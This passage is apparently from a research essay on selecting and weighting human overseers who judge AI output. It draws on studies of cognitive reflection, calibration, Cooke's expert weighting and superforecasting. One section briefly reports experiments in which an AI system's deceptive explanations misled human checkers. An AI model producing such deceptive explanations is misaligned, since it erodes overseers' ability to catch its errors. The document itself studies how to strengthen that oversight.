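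Scores on puzzles like the bat and ball therefore predict who can spot a false headline better than years of education do. The reason is less clear, because nobody knows exactly what the CRT measures, as Sultan and colleagues point out. It may measure effort. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had a d′ 0.6 higher than those from Lucid, another recruitment platform, perhaps because more of the Lucid users clicked through without reading. If careless people do badly on both the puzzles and the headlines, the correlation would be weaker among overseers who are paid well and checked regularly.

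Developers can also improve the conditions in which people judge. Showing the source of a headline raised d′ by 0.44, two thirds of the difference between high and low CRT scorers. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that people were worse at recognizing misinformation when rushed, so giving overseers more time may recover some sensitivity without any selection.

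### Bias toward one's own side

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak object that intelligence does little to reduce people's bias toward their own side. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car, and 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Other students read the same figures about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent half of the students were just as biased as the rest. Stanovich and West also examined 15 other issues and found none on which the more intelligent students showed less bias.

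All of these people were at university, so range restriction would weaken any correlation with intelligence. But it wouldn't usually reduce a correlation to zero, and several of the correlations were zero.

Intelligence does help when people know they have to set their beliefs aside. For example, the premises of a logic problem might be that everything people smoke is healthy and that people smoke cigarettes. It follows that cigarettes are healthy, even though that conclusion is absurd. SAT scores correlated at 0.41 and 0.47 with success on problems in which logic and belief conflict. Telling overseers to judge the reasoning and ignore the conclusion might therefore make better use of the more intelligent ones.

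But an instruction like this doesn't remove the bias. Researchers asked 1,325 Finnish adults to rate 50 fallacious arguments on subjects such as nuclear power and euthanasia, and told them to be objective and consider only the justification. Participants still preferred fallacies that supported their own views, whatever their thinking style. Open-minded people and those who understood scientific methods were better at recognising fallacies overall, though a person who disliked every argument would have looked equally good on that measure.

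More worryingly, good reasoners may be more biased, because they can find better excuses for what they already believe. Kahan (2013) contrasts this idea with the common view that the public misjudges risks because people don't think carefully enough. In a later experiment, Kahan and three colleagues showed people a table of results that was easy to misread. People with high numeracy usually interpreted it correctly when it was about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about gun control, they did so mainly if the correct answer suited their politics.

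Other researchers have struggled to replicate this finding. Sultan and colleagues cite failed replications with large, representative samples, and an earlier signal detection study by Batailler and colleagues found no sign of it in people's judgments of headlines. In the pooled data, however, politics shifted the response bias of people with high CRT scores slightly more than that of people with low scores. Even if this difference is real, it may not come from motivated reasoning. People who have read a lot about gun control may have sound reasons to doubt a surprising result, and most of these experiments measured participants' politics but not what they already knew.

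The pooled estimates imply that people with low CRT scores would believe a false headline that suits their politics about 40% of the time, while people with high scores would believe it about 24% of the time, despite their extra bias. On a true headline that goes against their politics, high scorers would be right 67% of the time and low scorers 65%. Selecting reflective overseers should therefore reduce the number of false claims they accept because the claims suit their politics, but it would hardly help them recognize true claims that don't.

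A developer who cares about this bias has to measure it directly. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes research by Nahon and colleagues that used statements for and against COVID-19 vaccines. The difference between a person's response bias on the two kinds of statement predicted belief in misinformation better than sensitivity did. A selection test could likewise contain equally sound and equally flawed arguments for both sides of a dispute. Balance also matters for fairness. Republicans' d′ was 0.42 lower than Democrats' in the pooled data, but Sultan and colleagues note that false news tends to favour Republican positions and true news Democratic ones, so the choice of headlines may have produced part of the gap.

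### Open-mindedness and errors in AI output

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT), which includes a willingness to revise one's opinions, might protect people from being misled by those opinions even if intelligence doesn't. Stanovich and Toplak asked Americans about long-standing conspiracy theories, some of them true. AOT scores correlated at 0.36 with the ability to tell the true theories from the false ones, while liberal politics correlated at 0.21. According to *Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning* (2024), AOT also predicted accuracy on reasoning problems better than cognitive reflection did.

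*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports that, of the traits it compared, only actively open-minded thinking predicted how accurately people estimated uncertain quantities. Open-minded people were more accurate because they collected more information before estimating. That habit would be more useful to overseers who can look things up or question an AI system than to those who see only a finished transcript.

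Liberals tend to score higher on the AOT scale, with a correlation of 0.36. If a developer kept only the top tenth of scorers, that group would average about 0.6 standard deviations more liberal than the whole pool. Stanovich and Toplak have good evidence that the scale measures more than politics. For example, liberals were more likely than conservatives to believe that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the 2024 attempt on his life, but people with high AOT scores were less likely than others to believe it. Still, a team of overseers that leans to one side will share some blind spots even if each member is open-minded.

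Few studies have compared any of these scores with the ability to catch errors in AI output, and the results are discouraging. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, high cognitive reflection did not reliably protect people from an AI system's deceptive explanations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Those with higher AOT scores were less accurate, with an odds ratio of 0.72 per unit on the scale. At that ratio, if one person was right 70% of the time, someone scoring one unit higher would be right about 63% of the time. Open-minded people may have been too receptive to the AI's plans. The result conflicts with most research on AOT and needs replication, but the task is the closest to an overseer's job.

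*Seeing the Lies* found only a small relationship between cognitive reflection and lie detection, as one would expect if the speakers show few signs of lying.

### What a reasoning test adds to a sample of the work

The bat-and-ball puzzle is so famous that many candidates will remember the answer. Researchers have written replacements, including those in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, but any current language model can solve them immediately, so a developer who tests candidates online without supervision may select those most willing to cheat. Supervision doesn't prevent faking on the actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale, because candidates can easily guess which answers an employer wants.

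The original CRT also has only three questions. For someone with a 50% chance of getting each one right, luck alone gives the score a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If a quarter of the candidates get all three right, the test can't identify the top tenth.

A developer who has a scored sample of the actual judging task has much less need for a reasoning test. In the running example, selecting people by a 30-item work sample raised average skill by 9.5 points. Suppose a reasoning test correlates at 0.35 with skill at the task, about the level of the better results above, and its errors are unrelated to luck on the work sample. Selecting the top tenth by the reasoning test alone would raise average skill by 4.9 points. Selecting them by the best combination of both tests would raise it by about 9.9 points, only 0.4 more than the work sample alone. Adding five items to the work sample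 would give the same improvement. Even a reasoning test that correlated at 0.5 with skill would add less than a point to the work sample's gain.

The case for reasoning tests is stronger when the developer has too few cases with trustworthy answers, or far more applicants than it can test on real work. It could then use a supervised test with new questions to shortlist applicants for the work sample. The developer would first have to give both tests to a few hundred people and check that the reasoning test predicts who catches the AI system's errors.

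## Does a calibration test show whose judgment to trust?

To score a calibration test, the examiner groups a person's answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. Two invented judges might get these results:

| Stated confidence | Share right, calibrated judge | Share right, overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 72% |
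| 100% | 100% | 85% |

Suppose a developer accepts, without checking, every verdict given with 90% confidence. One in ten of these verdicts will be wrong if they come from the calibrated judge, and more than one in four if they come from the overconfident judge. It takes many answers to tell the two judges apart, because even a perfectly calibrated person who claims 90% confidence on 20 answers will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time.

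### Calibration is only part of accuracy

The Brier score is a common way to grade stated probabilities. Suppose a judge gives a probability $f_i$ that each of $N$ outputs is sound, and $o_i$ is 1 if the output is sound and 0 if it isn't. The score is the average squared error:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, uses a version that adds up the errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score when there are two outcomes. In either version, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. In the first version, someone who believes the probability is $p$ but states $f$ can expect a score of $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $f = p$.

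The score splits into three parts. Put the outputs into groups by stated probability, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ outputs, a stated probability of $f_k$ and a share $\bar{o}_k$ that are really sound. If $\bar{o}$ is the share of all outputs that are sound, then

$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

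The calibration term measures the gap between stated probabilities and results, so zero is best. Resolution is larger when the share of sound outputs varies more between the judge's groups. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of outputs, so it is the same for every judge.

Suppose three judges estimate how likely each of 100 outputs is to be sound, and 50 of the outputs are sound. The first judge says 50% every time. The second says 80% for half of the outputs and 20% for the rest, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are sound. The third says 100% for half and 0% for the rest, but 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are sound.

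| | Always 50% | Calibrated, 80% or 20% | Overconfident, 100% or 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The first judge is perfectly calibrated but useless, because their answers don't separate good outputs from bad. The third judge is the best of the three, despite being the only one with a calibration error. A developer who knew the third judge's record could correct that error by reading "100%" as 90% and "0%" as 10%, which would lower the score to 0.09. No similar correction would make the first judge's answers useful.

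Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, draw a different lesson from a similar example. Two forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a chance below 50%, it rains on 1 day in 100, and when the second gives a chance above 50%, it rains on 99 days in 100. The second has a much better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17 on the scale used here. Nane and Cooke think this shows a fault in the score, because the second forecaster's percentages are badly wrong. Their complaint is fair if someone has to use the percentages as they stand, but a developer choosing between the two should prefer the second, who is on the right side of 50% on 99% of days, compared with 75% for the first.

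### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model, the best-tested method of weighting experts by calibration. Engineers and public health agencies use it to estimate quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

Experts first answer about ten seed questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each one they give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. If an expert is calibrated, 5% of true values should fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. With $n$ seed questions, expected shares $p_i$ and observed shares $s_i$, the analyst calculates

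$$2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the expert's calibration score, which Cooke now calls statistical accuracy.

An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. The analyst takes a scale wide enough to hold everybody's answers and finds the fraction of it, $w_i$, that each of the expert's four intervals covers. The information score is the average of $\sum p_i \ln(p_i/w_i)$ over the questions, and narrower ranges raise it. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

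Here are three invented experts who answer ten seed questions. For simplicity, they all centre their ranges on the middle of a 100-point scale.

| | Wide ranges | Medium ranges | Narrow ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of 90% range | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| True values below, in lower part, in upper part, above | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
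| Product | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.003 |
| Weight | 22% | 78% | under 1% |

The expert with narrow ranges misses six of the ten true values and loses almost all influence. Calibration mostly determines the weights because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. Analysts usually also give no weight to anyone below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that makes the combined answer score best on the seed questions. The group's answer to the real question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

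Most experts do badly on the calibration part. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three quarters of 530 experts would fail the test at the usual 5% level, even though the questions came from their own fields.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Giving every expert the same weight is a serious alternative to Cooke's weights, since Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, found that simple ways of combining forecasts often work about as well as complicated ones. Cooke's weights nearly always outperform equal weights on the seed questions used to set them, but this is weak evidence that they would do so on other questions. The true answers to the real questions seldom become known, so researchers set the weights on some seed questions and test them on others.

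Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised this problem and tested it on 14 studies, leaving out one seed question at a time and predicting its answer with weights based on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies. A result at least this good would happen about a fifth of the time if the methods were equally good. Clemen also asked whether experts have an incentive to answer every question honestly. They may not, because someone who wants to look calibrated can claim 80% confidence on ten easy questions and get two wrong on purpose.

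Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that leaving out one question favours experts who got that question wrong. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight, and their combined probability is 50% for each side. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability for the missing tail drops to 32%.

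The arithmetic is right, but the example depends on an exact tie. Averaged over many runs of tosses, leaving one toss out fairly estimates how well weights from a short test do on the next toss. If the weights do badly, it is probably because short tests make them unstable.

Cooke tested the weights by splitting 13 studies with many seed questions into halves and predicting each half from the other. The weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of this happening by luck as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.005. Both figures also assume that the comparisons are independent, although the two halves of a study share the same experts.

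Later tests used more data. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later raised the count to 42 of 49. This is strong evidence that the weights help on Cooke's own measure, the product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, the equally weighted groups did slightly better on new questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. The weighted groups won on the combined measure because their ranges were much narrower. Cooke also co-wrote both papers. Colson and Cooke review two analyses by Lin and Cheng that reached different conclusions about whether the weights help, and say that the figures in those analyses don't match the standard software.

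The gain in plain accuracy is smaller. Cooke and colleagues report that the middle estimates of their weighted groups were 65% better than a simple average of the experts' middle estimates. But combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already gave a 46% improvement, so the weighting itself added about 13%. That gain was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members 1,000 times, which would make no difference on average if the experts were interchangeable. In 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, compared with two or three studies expected by chance. So some experts stay better calibrated than others from one question to the next. This consistency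 could come from knowledge or from a habit of giving wide enough ranges. Nane and Cooke found only a weak rank correlation (0.25) between calibration and how close experts' middle estimates came to the truth.

### Are confident judges better judges?

A developer without any seed questions would gain nothing by picking people who sound sure of themselves for lie detection, where Aamodt and Custer found almost no link between confidence and accuracy. In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (1997), DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues similarly found a correlation of 0.04 across 18 samples. They also found that confident judges were more inclined to believe people, whether or not those people were telling the truth. Confidence may be a better guide to accuracy in judging written arguments, where judges have more evidence, although Burgman and colleagues found that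 experts' high opinions of themselves and one another didn't clearly predict accuracy either.

Comparing people's overall confidence is also the wrong test for many purposes. A developer may care more about whether an overseer is more confident when right than when wrong, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. One measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the person's confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong.

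Suppose Dana and Eli each get 70 of 100 verdicts right, and each calls half of the verdicts "sure". Dana is right on 45 of the 50 sure verdicts and 25 of the others, which gives a metacognitive sensitivity of 0.74. Eli is right on 35 of the 50 in each group, for a sensitivity of 0.5. If a reliable expert rechecks the 50 unsure verdicts, Dana's batch ends up 95% correct and Eli's 85%. Eli could be perfectly calibrated by giving 70% confidence on every verdict, but Dana is much more useful to a developer who can have some verdicts rechecked.

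The measure is flawed because it depends on the task as well as the person. Almost anybody looks self-aware on a mixture of trivial and impossible questions. Researchers therefore often use meta-d′, which expresses the information in a person's confidence on the same scale as d′, the measure of their skill at the task itself, so that the two can be compared. It is simpler for a developer to give all candidates the same items and compare people of similar accuracy.

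Working with an AI system seems to make self-assessment harder. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with an AI system's help. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI were worse at judging how well they had done.

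In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied people's confidence in a model's answers. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An overseer's confidence may therefore depend as much on the model's style as on the overseer, so a developer should measure it on outputs like those the overseer will judge.

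### What training changes

Kelly and Mandel report in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are very well calibrated. All of them get the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered essential. Commercial courses try to make people equally well calibrated in a few hours.

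Kelly and Mandel tested one such course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. It taught them to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. It also had them choose between betting on their answer and spinning a wheel whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. Someone who claims 80% confidence but would rather spin the wheel should claim less. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about the populations of cities and gave 90% confidence ranges for 20 more.

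The analysts started out overconfident about their ranges and underconfident on the true-or-false questions. After the course they were better calibrated on the ranges but even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. The errors in the two tasks then nearly cancelled out, so overconfidence averaged over both fell from 21 percentage points to 1. People who improved more on one task didn't improve more on the other. There was no control group, but practice alone would hardly explain why calibration improved on one task and worsened on the other. The course probably taught people to claim less confidence in general, rather than to recognise when they were likely to be wrong.

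This is like a judge becoming stricter without becoming more skilled. The same pattern appeared in perception experiments with 518 adults: feedback after every answer improved calibration but not metacognitive sensitivity, even after seven days. Feedback doesn't always improve calibration, either. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) found no gain from either of two kinds of feedback. Open-minded thinkers were better calibrated throughout, but they didn't improve more than others.

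The analysts' results also suggest that calibration doesn't transfer well between tasks. The same people were overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another set about the same subject. An overseer who is well calibrated about short factual answers could easily be overconfident about long proofs.

### Using an overseer's confidence

UK AISI's research agenda suggests giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters and to doubtful verdicts from any rater. It lists both ideas as open questions.

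Giving less weight to doubtful verdicts has a sound basis in theory. If judges are independent and each has a probability $p$ of being right, the best way to combine their votes on a question with two equally likely answers is to give each vote a weight of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge who is 95% likely to be right gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is 60% likely gets 0.41, so one 95% judge outvotes seven 60% judges. But if the judge who claims 95% is overconfident and is right only 75% of the time, the correct weight is 1.10, and three 60% judges should win. A developer can guard against this by using seeded items to measure how often each judge is right when claiming 95%, and basing the weight on that. In RLHF, the developer could also train the reward model to treat a hesitant preference as 60% likely to be right instead of certain.

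Experiments on pairs of people give this approach some support. Bahrami and colleagues, whose 2010 work the agenda suggests adapting, found that two people who discussed what they had seen could do better than either alone if they were about equally good at the task. If one was much worse, the pair did worse than its better member. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) took the more confident person's answer to each question, without letting the pair talk. These answers were more accurate than the better member's on ordinary questions, but on questions that most people get wrong, the less confident person was more often right. Confidence weighting could therefore make a panel less accurate when a fluent argument with a hidden flaw has misled most of its members.

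The case for giving less weight to poorly calibrated people is weaker. Cooke's results are the closest evidence for it, but they concern estimates of quantities, and his weights also depend on how informative the experts are. A developer who used calibration alone would keep the judge who always says 50% and discount the overconfident one who is right 90% of the time. Measuring calibration also requires questions with known answers, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. Himmelstein and colleagues list calibration among the traits that predict a forecaster's accuracy, but past accuracy is a more consistent predictor than any of them.

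## Does a record of accurate forecasts predict future accuracy?

Forecasts are easy to score because the outcomes eventually become known. Researchers have also tried harder to find people with exceptional judgment in forecasting than in any other field, which is why Irving and Askell modeled their search for superjudges on this work.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which beat the other four in each of the first two years.

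In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012 and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Forecasters gave a probability for each possible outcome and could revise it until the question closed, which took 109 days on average.

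The project used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a question with two possible outcomes, someone who gave 75% to the one that happened scored 0.125. Spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes would have scored 0.53 on average. The forecasters averaged 0.30, and according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best individual in the second year scored 0.14. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer, and anyone who stuck to easy ones would have looked skilled, so the researchers compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

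Forecasters also got much better feedback than journal reviewers or passport officers do. The project recalculated their scores every time a question closed and published the leaders' names. It paid the same amount to everyone who answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy.

Good forecasters tended to stay good. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average forecaster had answered 15 of them. Over the other 174 questions, the two groups' standardised scores differed by an average of 0.54, nearly twice the standard deviation of forecasters' overall averages (0.29).

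Some of that gap wasn't due to skill, because the project had randomly given some people training or teammates, and both made forecasts more accurate. But Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, found similar consistency among 515 forecasters who worked alone. When they randomly split each person's questions into two sets of about 21, accuracy on the two sets correlated at 0.74.

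### Did superforecasters regress to the mean?

After each season, the project took the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the next season. The project's paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters defied "expectations of regression toward the mean 2 years in a row". AI Impacts is more cautious, saying that there was some regression and that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

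Even 70% is far more than selection alone would produce. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations between forecasters' rankings in successive seasons of 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for the next. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.4, people in the top 2% one season average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean that season, but only about 1.0 the next. About one in eight would reach the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, which is higher than the correlation between two halves of the same person's forecasts.

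The obvious explanation is that the project changed the superforecasters' working conditions as soon as it had chosen them. They now shared information and argued with other excellent forecasters, and had a title to live up to. Even ordinary teams were much more accurate than people working alone. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a correlation of 0.30 between random assignment to a team and accuracy, equivalent to a lead of about 0.6 standard deviations. Elite teammates may well have helped more. The rule for keeping the superforecaster title may also have been looser than the rule for winning it.

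The project's researchers concluded that superforecasters were partly discovered and partly created. The distinction matters to a developer deciding which of the project's methods to copy when choosing overseers. Picking the top 2% of candidates and leaving them to work alone would probably gain much less than the superforecasters' later record suggests. To measure how much selection contributed, researchers would have to put some randomly chosen forecasters in teams with the same status and support.

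### What predicts accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known predictors of forecasting skill into five families, roughly from strongest to weakest:

- accuracy on earlier questions
- agreement with other forecasters, which researchers can measure before anyone knows the outcomes
- behaviour, such as how often people revise their forecasts
- psychological traits, including intelligence and open-mindedness
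- expertise, whether shown by a knowledge test, a CV or the forecaster's own opinion

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied a later IARPA tournament that used volunteers in its first season and people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in its second. The table shows correlations with accuracy, where positive numbers mean better forecasts.

| | Good Judgment Project, 743 people | Good Judgment Project, 515 working alone | Later tournament, volunteers | Later tournament, Mechanical Turk |
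|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | – | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| Intelligence tests | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Education | – | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
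| Self-rated expertise | – | 0.00 | – | – |

Past accuracy is the best predictor in every group that has a figure for it. The most accurate tenth of the 515 people on one set of questions would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the whole group in accuracy on the other set. The top tenth by intelligence would average about 0.5 above. Atanasov and Himmelstein also fitted a statistical model that considered all the measures together and dropped any that added too little to the prediction. With past accuracy and forecasting behaviour included, the model dropped intelligence, open-mindedness, political knowledge, education and self-rated expertise.

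Traits are still useful before a forecaster has a record. Himmelstein and colleagues found that they helped predict accuracy at the start of a tournament, but that past accuracy became the better predictor as questions closed. Intelligence may also matter less with practice. Mellers and colleagues found that scores on a test of visual patterns correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and only 0.10 on the last 50.

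Range restriction probably lowers these correlations. The project required a bachelor's degree, and the 743 forecasters scored about as well on the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Intelligence tests and education would presumably both be more useful to a developer choosing from a broader group of applicants. The figure of −0.01 for education compares people with an advanced degree to people who mostly have only a bachelor's degree.

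Frequent revision appears to be the best predictor after past accuracy, mainly because forecasters who revise often are keeping up with the news. A question about whether Assad will survive until January is easier to answer in late December than in October, so people who come back to it have an advantage. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast, the number of revisions no longer predicted accuracy. An overseer who reads an argument once and gives a verdict can't benefit from later news.

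The size of revisions is more informative. Among the people working alone, those who changed their forecasts in small steps were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.45. This may be partly because someone whose first forecast is good doesn't need a large correction.

In an earlier study of experts, Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas to explain events, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who rely on a single big idea. This well-known predictor did not hold up among the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, where the foxes' advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that questionnaires that measure this trait stop working once people know which answers make them look good.

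Among the people working alone, resolution on one set of questions correlated at 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other set, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most forecasters were fairly well calibrated, but the best ones were better at telling which events would happen.

### How long a record has to be

Telling the Future, a newsletter by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, says that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Whether a developer needs that many depends on what it wants to do. The Spearman–Brown formula, applied to the correlation of 0.74 between sets of about 21 questions, gives these reliabilities:

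| Resolved questions | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 21 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

Results from the larger group that Mellers and colleagues studied suggest slightly lower figures, with a reliability of 0.88 for people who had answered an average of 121 questions. Either way, 20 or 30 resolved questions are enough to drop the worst forecasters or pick a good half of the group. Finding the top 2% takes more questions, because in a large pool a few lucky people will be mixed in with the few excellent ones.

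In the later tournament, the volunteers answered an average of only about 14 questions each. These short records help to explain why their accuracy on one set of questions correlated at just 0.36 with their accuracy on another.

A longer record can't correct for change over time. Random halves of one person's record cover the same months and the same news, but a new season brings new events, and people's interest or free time may change. The correlation drops from 0.74 within a record to about 0.4 between seasons, though this may partly reflect a difference in scoring, since the project's rankings used the median score for any question a person skipped. A developer should still expect an old record to be less informative than a recent one of the same length. With a correlation of 0.4, keeping the top tenth improves average accuracy by 0.7 standard deviations in the next season, about half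 of the gain within a season.

### A one-hour test

A forecasting record takes months to build, so Mark Himmelstein, Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, have developed a test that takes about an hour. Telling the Future describes its tasks. In some, people continue a pattern, such as a series of numbers. Others test whether people treat 9 in 100 as more likely than 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number, whether they revise a probability by the right amount when they learn something new, and whether they can apply a stated rule for choosing between options. The test also includes some real forecasting questions, which take a month or more to resolve, so the complete score isn't available the same day.

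An early version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reported that the test explained over 60% of the variation in how accurately people forecast other events, and that the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. The newest version puts the share for the whole test at 75%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87, far above the 0.2 to 0.3 that general intelligence tests usually reach. Sensitivity to base rates (how often something happens in general) and skill at revising probabilities each predicted accuracy even among people of similar general intelligence.

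The results for superforecasters are less impressive. Two thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile, so a developer who kept the top quarter of scorers would turn away a third of them. Nearly all of them should have scored that high if their skill was in the top 2% among the people tested and the test correlated with skill at 0.87.

There are two likely reasons, and both may be right. Telling the Future notes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, so much of the 75% may come from separating poor forecasters from competent ones. Superforecasters may also be less exceptional than their title implies when they work alone on an unfamiliar test, as regression to the mean would predict. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters.

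If that last result holds up, excellent forecasters are much easier to find than the 2% figure suggests. To hire 10,000 of them, an organisation would have to test 50,000 people instead of 500,000. The same may not be true of people who judge arguments, but the result would show that a title can be rare because of where the organisers set the cutoff.

### Track records against credentials

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock became interested in scoring forecasts in the 1980s, when he noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He asked professionals to estimate the probabilities of events up to five years away, such as a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa. The experts often struggled to do better than simple statistical rules, or even chance.

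Experts who were in more demand as advisers and in the media were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Experts' ratings of how relevant their expertise was to a question had no clear relationship with their calibration. A job title doesn't improve anyone's score in a forecasting tournament, which is why *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) calls tournaments "level-playing-field competitions."

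The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the two kinds of judge more directly. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They forecast long-term threats to humanity and also answered questions about the next few years, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on these resolved questions.

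A good general record therefore made up for a lack of specialist training, which it plainly didn't for the outsiders who took GPQA. Forecasters can read the specialists' published work, and few questions about the next three years require deriving a result in organic chemistry. The tournament also rewarded participants for persuading one another, so superforecasters may have learned from the specialists who took part. The 38 questions, many of them on related subjects, are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either group.

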